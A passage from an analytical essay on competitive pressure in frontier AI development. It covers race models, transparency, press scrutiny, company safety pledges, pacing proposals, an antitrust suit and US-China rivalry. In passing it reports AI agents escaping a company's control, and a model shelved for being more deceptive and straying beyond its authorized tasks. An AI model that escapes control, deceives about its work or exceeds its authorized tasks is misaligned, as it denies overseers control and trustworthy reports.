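where its lead is its own score minus its rival's, and m is decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. With luck in the model, µ describes only how widely capabilities vary.

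Revealing capabilities has opposite effects here, depending on how close the states are. If they learn that one is far ahead, both relax, because the other is unlikely to catch up. If they learn that they are close, they cut safety sharply, because a small gain could decide the race.

Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (m). In an example with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge makes the race more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. Luck makes close rivals much more cautious when they can see each other's progress, because a small cut in safety no longer makes a win likely. It has less effect on a secret race, where much of the danger comes from states that know they are weak and gamble anyway.

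In this model, publicity does harm only when decisiveness is high, and not always then. If there is no luck, the 2013 formulas apply again, and in this example they give a risk of about 49% with either kind of knowledge. The first row of the table above also has no luck, and there publicity lowers the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the range was much narrower. If AI develops in the same way, publishing capabilities would be fairly safe early on and more dangerous as AGI got close, which is when the public would most want to know about them.

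They also use historical examples, treating the missile gap as a case of dangerous private knowledge and the space race after Sputnik as a sprint between close rivals who could see each other's progress. The examples make the mechanism easier to picture but are a poor test of it, because the researchers chose them to fit. The missile gap also fits poorly with a theory about states that know their own strength, since the United States feared it was behind when it was actually ahead.

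Little experimental evidence supports the idea that competitors relax when they see they are behind. In their laboratory race, Fernández Domingos and Han found weak evidence that players who trailed after a safe round were more likely to take a risk.

### When the loser can cause the disaster

The analysis so far has assumed that only the winner's AI could go wrong. In practice, every competitor tests powerful systems during the race, and an accident at the company in third place could also harm everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues account for this by making overall safety depend on both the winner's and the loser's precautions.

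This makes the race more dangerous, because each side benefits less from its own caution. Some of a state's precautions now help only if its rival wins, an outcome it doesn't value much. Suppose neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities, and enmity is 1. If the winner and loser matter equally, each side's caution is worth half as much to it as when only the winner matters. It therefore chooses half as much safety, unless its incentive for caution was already more than enough for maximum safety. With enmity at 0.9, the reduction is 45%.

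When states know their own capabilities, the weaker side usually takes more risks and usually loses, so the danger rises as the loser's conduct matters more to the outcome. The researchers' simulations show the same pattern when capabilities are public knowledge. Watching only the leading company would therefore miss part of the danger.

### Checking that a rival keeps its word

In these models, teams learn each other's capabilities but never how careful their rivals are. Each team also chooses how careful to be only once, so it couldn't respond even if it found out. Yet much of the information people want from public scrutiny is about safety practice, such as whether a company monitors its AI agents or finishes its tests before a release. A company could publish that without revealing how close it is to AGI.

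Information is more useful when competitors can respond to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. A disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment, but only after the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research. The firms can race or keep pace with safety research.

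A firm that breaks a mutual understanding to go slowly gains a lead before its rival notices. Suppose that going slowly to do safety research halves the pace of development, and that a firm's new models stay hidden for six months. A firm that works at full speed for those six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. The longer models stay hidden, the more tempting it is to break the understanding.

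When the danger is moderate, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh see this as an argument for placing outside evaluators in companies, and mention METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as a candidate. So even information about capability can make a race safer, if competitors use it to check that nobody is exceeding the safe pace.

Transparency has limits in this model too. If the danger is low, no amount of transparency will stop the firms from racing, and if the danger is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace even if each sees the other's progress only after a long delay. Racing also remains an equilibrium however quickly each firm can see the other's work, so even when transparency makes restraint possible, each firm must still expect the other to hold back.

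Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines how quickly a rival notices when a firm stops for good. If the rival takes too long, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would lose ground while the danger continued. In the paper's example, though, the average delay would have to be about fifteen times the average wait for a disaster for this to happen.

They also find that faster detection can backfire. A firm that doubts its rival will ever stop may prefer to keep going until it sees the rival stop, and quick detection reduces what it loses by waiting. If both firms wait, neither stops. Speeding up detection further solves the problem, because a firm that stops first can then expect a sensible rival to follow almost at once. By the paper's formulas, the problem arises in the example only when each firm thinks there is roughly a 7 to 12% chance that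 its rival is willing to stop at all. That is deep distrust, so the result is a weak argument against monitoring companies whose leaders say they would slow down if the others did.

Publishing companies' safety practices could also make the race more dangerous. Players in the laboratory race tended to copy their rival's last choice, even when it was careless. If companies behave the same way, news that one has dropped a precaution could lead others to drop it too. Publicity would then need to come with some penalty for carelessness.

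### Whether the press could supply the penalty

Customers could penalize careless companies by refusing to buy from them, provided somebody told them which companies those were. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) model this without government regulation. Developers make safe or unsafe products. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a careful news outlet that costs them something, or follow a free one that guesses at random. Developers and users both tend to imitate whoever is doing well.

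Suppose a sale is worth 0.4 to a developer and making the product safe costs 0.1. If all users follow a careful outlet that is right 90% of the time, a safe developer earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.26, and an unsafe one earns only 0.04. If users adopt everything without checking, the safe developer earns 0.3 and the unsafe one 0.4, so making the product safe is more profitable only when users pay attention.

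This produces cycles in which good reporting makes products safer, so users stop paying for it and trust every product. Unsafe developers then move in, and careful reporting becomes valuable again. The system can also collapse into a state where developers make only unsafe products and nobody buys them, as happened from 38.6% of the starting points the researchers tried. In one pair of runs, safe development survived when half the developers started out safe and collapsed when 45% did. The collapse may not be permanent, since simulated populations recovered when a few members tried new strategies at random. Safe development also failed when reporting was too inaccurate, or when safety cost developers more than about 0.25.

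Good reporting can't be taken for granted either. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add regulators to the model and let commentators decide whether to investigate or guess. When users follow their advice, investigating pays if it costs less than

p × (b + w)

where p is the chance that a guess is wrong, b is the reward for being right and w is the damage to a commentator's reputation from being wrong. If b is 1 and guesses are wrong half the time, an investigation is worth up to 0.5 when mistakes cost nothing, and up to 1 when a mistake costs as much as a correct report earns. When mistakes cost commentators little, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development rises.

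These models make a stronger case for press scrutiny of ordinary AI products than for press scrutiny as a protection against loss of control. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues count only harm to a product's own users, who can avoid it by not buying the product, whereas loss of control could also harm people who never bought it. Their model also has no final goal, such as AGI, that would tempt a developer to accept a bad reputation for a while.

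### Warnings that reveal progress

News about a company's safety sometimes also reveals its progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory with solid evidence that its AI has a dangerous ability. Publishing a warning lets other people protect themselves, for example by fixing vulnerable software. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival will suspect that the laboratory is ahead and may speed up.

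Companies do react to signs of a rival's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

The most advanced laboratories lose most when a rival speeds up, so they publish warnings less often. In Ding's worked example, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of a danger publish it, compared with 28% of the others. About 61% of the warnings cause the rival to accelerate, but overall warnings still reduce the chance of an accident by about 0.02 percentage points. Paying laboratories much more to publish would produce more warnings, but the rival would then accelerate after every one, and the chance of an accident would rise by about 0.08 percentage points.

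If laboratories can also report privately to the people who need to fix the problem, the share of public warnings that cause acceleration drops from 61% to 8%. The reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, to about 0.16 points, even though a private report protects fewer people than a public one. The numbers are invented, and the result assumes that the rival never learns of the private reports, which is optimistic because AI companies are poorly protected against spies.

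Ding also shows that a laboratory's published warnings reduce the overall risk if all it gains from them is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. This is because it would not publish a warning if it expected the rival's reaction to do more harm than the warning did good. The reduction is no longer guaranteed when a warning also brings publicity or a subsidy, or when a faster race would mostly endanger people whose losses the laboratory ignores.

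Under confidential reporting, the public can't see what companies report or whether they report at all, which is a drawback for anyone who wants wider public involvement. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold mandatory records of companies' safety tests, which it could compare with the published warnings to find out what the companies had left out.

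## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

As with the players in the laboratory race, we can't observe how real companies would have acted without competition. Every frontier company has competitors, and there is no version of the past few years in which one worked alone to compare against.

The reasons companies give aren't enough to show how much competition affected their decisions, because a company looks better if it blames rivals when it loosens a safeguard and credits its own principles when it holds back a product. It is more revealing to compare what a company does alone with what it says it would do if its rivals had to do the same. Its opinion of the danger is the same in both cases, so the difference roughly measures the effect of competition. The measure is rough because a company gives up nothing by supporting a rule that may never become law.

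### Promises with a way out

Most frontier companies have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they will test for and the protections they will need before going further. These frameworks are voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Some AI companies' safety frameworks let them lower their protections in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic said in a footnote to its October 2024 policy that it might lower its own protections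 if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the overall risk.

The reasoning makes sense for a single company, because once a dangerous model is on the market, a second one adds less danger than the first did. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's condition would keep it somewhat above that standard, which could still be very low. The clauses show that companies expected competition to affect their safety work, but not that it had already done so.

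Anthropic provided better evidence on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to pause. The first version, published in September 2023, had committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

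Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to narrow its AI safety pledge reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

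This is the closest the record comes to an admission of competitive pressure. Still, Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the pledge. A promise to pause doesn't affect a company's business while its models are weak, but by 2026 this one might soon have done serious harm to Anthropic's. Competition explains why a pause would be harmful to the company, but not why it made the promise. Shapero reports that Anthropic also gave a reason that didn't depend on rivals, which was that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. If experts can't agree where the danger begins, a fixed trigger is hard to apply even for a company with no competitors.

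The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks "competitive pressures" is an oversimplified explanation of Anthropic's decision, but not a wrong one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety commitments worthless.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, separate from the company's own roadmap, and has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic had revised version 3.0 three times by 26 May, according to its list of versions. Some of those revisions may have been minor, but a company can change such rules whenever it likes.

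### Faster tests and late reports

The evidence of hurried testing comes mostly from 2025. In April of that year, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check its new models for dangers, after allowing months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed pressure to release quickly. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

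Both accounts could be true. Automated tests are faster, but they find only what their designers thought to look for, so they might miss the kind of danger that took people two months to notice. The accusation came from unnamed people, and nobody outside OpenAI could compare the old tests with the new ones.

Companies also released models without the safety reports that should have accompanied them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no separate report, saying it was not a frontier model.

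Neither company mentioned competition. A missing report is weaker evidence of competitive pressure than a shortened test, because writing up existing results takes little time away from development. The delay may only mean that nobody at Google thought the report important enough to hold up the launch.

### A request for brakes

In July 2026, employees of competing companies said in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that none of their employers could easily slow down alone. The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later had 1,171. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

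The signatories thought that AI might soon automate AI research and could then become too capable for people to control. They wrote that companies and countries were all "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

As Stan explains, the letter's signatories wanted the option of slowing down later. That made the letter easy to support, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Meta declined to comment. Some coverage exaggerated the request, including ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), whose headline described a demand that the letter did not contain.

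The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure, because many of the signatories help decide what to train and when. It can't establish how strong the pressure is, because the signatories selected themselves and executives have an interest in describing their haste as something only a government can fix. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

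In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's escaped agents had shown what a more capable group might do. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk.

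His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman soon said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). The commitment is close to the arrangement Fudenberg and Koh favour. But the presence of evaluators doesn't by itself slow a company down. Amodei left the measures that would directly slow development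 to agreements with rivals, as one would expect if competition were the obstacle.

### The antitrust dispute

Agreements between AI companies to slow down may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may improve its product as slowly as it likes, but if several agree to go slowly, they look much like a cartel restricting supply. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from the government.

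*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes what happened next. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued those companies and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages.

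The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* built their case almost entirely from public statements, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe the alleged deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent. They don't claim that the companies invented their safety concerns.

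These are allegations, and the public statements can be read in more than one way. Companies can work together on safety without promising anything about speed. These companies could well have discussed how to test models and never agreed to delay one.

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, and the administration dismissed the idea as the companies' attempt to protect themselves from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

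A lot depends on how broad the exemption would be. Amodei wanted a narrow one for safety conversations, while Law360 describes a broad one that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Companies could use the narrow exemption to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. The broad one could also let them agree on when to release products, which would benefit them commercially whether or not AI was dangerous.

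Antitrust law therefore adds to the pressure in one respect, by making a joint slowdown legally risky. Each company is still free to slow down alone, but that is when it has the most to lose. The law did not stop companies from talking, though, since OpenAI was already working with its rivals without a waiver.

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

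### Models that companies held back

AI companies can withhold a finished model despite competitive pressure, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to a Reuters report that month, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

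Those faults would also have hurt sales, since a business that gives an AI agent access to its files doesn't want one that lies about what it did there. OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and still had a new flagship to sell. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision shows that an AI company will sometimes hold back a model despite competition, but we can't infer from it what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved and only its safety staff thought was dangerous.

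Moonshot's decision is closer to that test. The Chinese company removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported that month in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. Some customers would have paid for that ability, since people need to find security holes to fix them.

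However, the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, after which users could try to train the missing skills back in. Giving up those skills was a small but real sacrifice by a company that was trying to catch up. Based on the race models, one would expect such a company to be less careful than the leader.

The restraint that looks most expensive came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also announced that Anthropic would not make new frontier models generally available until it had better filters against misuse. The main purposes of the delay were to improve the security of the model's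 weights and its alignment, according to the announcement quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety.

Anthropic's interest in security is partly commercial, because a thief who copied the weights would have its most valuable product. Better alignment could also make the product easier to sell. But a company that cared only about its lead this quarter would have started the training run in November and improved security during the run.

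### How much time a delay buys

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how quickly AI might automate its own development, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who gives the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low.

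The two judgements are compatible. Anthropic may lose six weeks in getting its next model to market, while everyone else gains two or three days to prepare. The gain is so much smaller partly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods, with help from existing models, and use the results when training starts in January.

So the estimate doesn't prove that acting alone is useless, because the delay might still be short if every company in the world postponed pretraining for six weeks and carried on with everything else.

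Rivals also limit how long a company can delay progress by stopping alone, because the delay can't exceed the company's lead. If the leader is three months ahead and stops completely, the runner-up reaches the same point three months later. If the runner-up stops instead, there is no delay unless the leader relaxes because nobody is chasing it. Amodei estimates such leads at a few months over American rivals and usually no more than six to twelve months over Chinese ones, while his target was an extra year or two.

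Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

Lifland estimated how long each version would delay two milestones if companies applied it throughout the period of rapid automation. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

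| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

The delays are modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. All three columns depend on one group's model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland also stresses that his medians come from very wide ranges.

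The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer is far too small. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the new measures to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Lifland objects because he believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

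The waiting period comes closest to isolating the effect of competition. Anthropic's chief executive proposed 60 to 90 days for everyone and promised 14 for his own company in the same essay, so his view of the danger was the same for both. Taken at face value, this means Anthropic would wait another 46 to 76 days if its rivals had to wait too. But the company called the 14 days an experiment and a first small step, so it may have started low to learn how a waiting period works. That explanation will be much harder to believe if the wait is still 14 days after a year of successful trials.

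### When competition makes companies more careful

Amodei thinks competition can also do good. He founded Anthropic partly on the theory that a careful company could push the others to improve, which he calls a "Race to the Top". One way is through hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

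He is describing his own company's success, and he names no practice that spread this way. But the mechanism is plausible, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and many of them worry about safety. Altman quickly promised to match Anthropic's outside evaluators, which is a public example of one company following another's lead, although he may simply have agreed with the idea.

Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic draws other companies into both a race to be safest and a race to build superintelligence. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, so he doubts that better safety practices make up for the extra speed.

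Companies will copy a practice that helps them recruit and takes little time. They have much less reason to copy a long pause, because a company that keeps working gets ahead of those that pause.

### Money and other motives

Dave Karpf, who studies the public writings of technology executives, offers a simpler explanation for Anthropic's interest in slowing down, which is that the leading company benefits from rules that keep everyone in the same order. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei published his September essay. It had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

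This theory explains the timing well, but it explains the other supporters less well. Altman and Musk also responded favourably, even though OpenAI was losing to Anthropic, according to Karpf, and a company that is behind would be expected to resist a rule that keeps it behind. They could still have a commercial motive if slower development let them catch up, or if strict rules kept newcomers out. The theory also does not predict that Anthropic would delay its own training run two months later.

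Going public also gives a company reasons both to hurry and to be careful, because investors want growth but dislike scandals. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares, which were already trading, rose about 8% on the morning it announced its delay. One morning's trading proves little, but the rise doesn't suggest that investors punished the company for caution. If investors routinely reacted this way, companies would have less to fear from slowing down than they claim.

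The public record probably makes companies look more restrained than they are, because a company has good reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety but usually doesn't disclose that it skipped a test. Outsiders learn of a skipped test only if somebody talks. The record also doesn't show how often companies considered a delay and rejected it because a rival was about to launch.

Internal schedules and messages would be much better evidence. They could show whether managers cut a test after news of a competitor's model or had already planned to cut it. *Buist v. Anthropic* might eventually reveal some of them. If the case survives the early motions, the plaintiffs can demand what the companies wrote to each other and to their own staff about how fast to go.

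## Whether the United States and China are racing to AGI

American companies that oppose new rules often give China as the reason. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". If the warning is right, a slowdown among American companies would hold back only the United States.

Two governments can compete over AI without racing to AGI. A racing government would want to reach AGI before its rival and would probably say so, at least in private. It would also spend heavily on that goal, keep its methods secret and speed up when its rival did. Any of these signs can be misleading. For example, politicians may announce a race and then not spend money on it, and the United States funded the Manhattan Project without telling the public it existed.

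### What the United States has said and done

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, called it "imperative" that America and its allies win. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's September 2026 statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

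The commission named AGI as the goal, but Trump didn't specify one. In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote that the Trump administration seemed more sceptical about AGI than Joe Biden's had been, and more interested in keeping American technology dominant around the world.

Trump has since renamed AI "super intelligence" because he dislikes the word "artificial". The "super intelligence (SI) chips" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) are ordinary AI chips. The use of the phrase in American documents is therefore not evidence of a plan to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

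Most of the money comes from private investors. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) puts the industry's capital spending at up to $9 trillion over the next five years. He says the federal centre that sets AI standards has a budget of $10 million, less than a leading company pays one senior researcher. The companies are spending as if they were in a race, but the government has not taken over the work and spends little on overseeing it.

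Chip controls are the clearest case of the US government acting against China. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, reportedly in part to protect an American lead in AGI. Under Trump, the government has repeatedly loosened those controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently. A government that expected ruin if it came second would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it win. The sales make more sense if the aim is to keep the world buying American technology.

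In mid-November 2026 the US government tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which the existing controls allowed. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centre operators must also identify their users, and sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips in foreign data centres entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

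The officials behind the policy disagreed. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although Commerce issued it. American policy looks more like a dispute over whether to hold China back or trade with it than like a crash programme.

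### What China has said and done

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that the country's leaders had not made it a national priority. The government was instead promoting the use of AI throughout the economy, through its AI+ Initiative, to help China move away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of heavy investment in a Manhattan-type project.

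A Chinese expert at a dialogue in Tokyo said there was some interest in AGI in China but that it was not driving Party policy or investors' decisions, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) describes China as treating AI as infrastructure and says it may be years ahead in using AI in factories, ports and hospitals.

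Some signs do suggest that China may be pursuing AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment, and a Reuters report that the authorities had told the country's AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. But a government might protect its experts and pay for data centres even if it wanted better factories rather than AGI.

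In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover restricted models that companies deploy overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licences for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

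The draft is weak evidence of a race to AGI because it leaves so much open. Physicists in the 1940s stopped publishing on fission, whereas Moonshot put the weights of its best model online less than three weeks after China proposed the controls. A government trying to reach AGI first would have good reason to stop such a release. Open release wins users and goodwill abroad for a country that is behind, so it fits ordinary commercial rivalry well.

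China has also asked for international rules. In 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan on AI governance, and Chinese experts launched a counterpart to Western AI safety institutes. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see strong interest in cooperation, but a country can propose limits while racing, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, and a country that is behind benefits from rules that slow the leader.

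### How far behind China is

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

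Colossus 2 therefore has roughly fourteen times as much capacity. Epoch AI also estimates, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, fourteenfold growth takes nearly three years. This is only a rough guide to how far behind China is, because it compares two buildings rather than two countries and leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

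Amodei estimates that the best Chinese models, by contrast, are usually no more than six to twelve months behind the best American ones. Abiri cites a comparison in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in the thirteen months up to early 2025. Chinese companies can do so much with less computing power partly because a follower can learn from published research and train its models on the answers of a leader's models.

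The shortage of chips makes China's intentions harder to judge. A government that badly wanted AGI but could not buy enough chips might build much the same data centres as one that didn't care about it. However, the absence of a giant Chinese training site is more informative than the absence of Soviet missile sites was around 1960, because a data centre that uses as much power as a city is difficult to hide.

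If an American company stopped for a year, China could overtake it by continuing at its present pace, even if the Chinese government isn't racing. But if Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, they would slow down too. How much they copy may therefore matter more to an American decision to slow down than whether Beijing has a secret plan for AGI.

### The argument that the race is an American story

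Ó hÉigeartaigh argues against the race narrative in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the strong version of the narrative, a contest for lasting global dominance, comes almost entirely from the West. He writes that it "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He says the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

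He adds that many of the people telling the story benefit from it. He and Loke point out that American companies have used the Chinese threat to ask for more energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The missile gap is a good example. But a claim can be true even if a company benefits from it, so the evidence about what China is doing is the stronger part of the argument.

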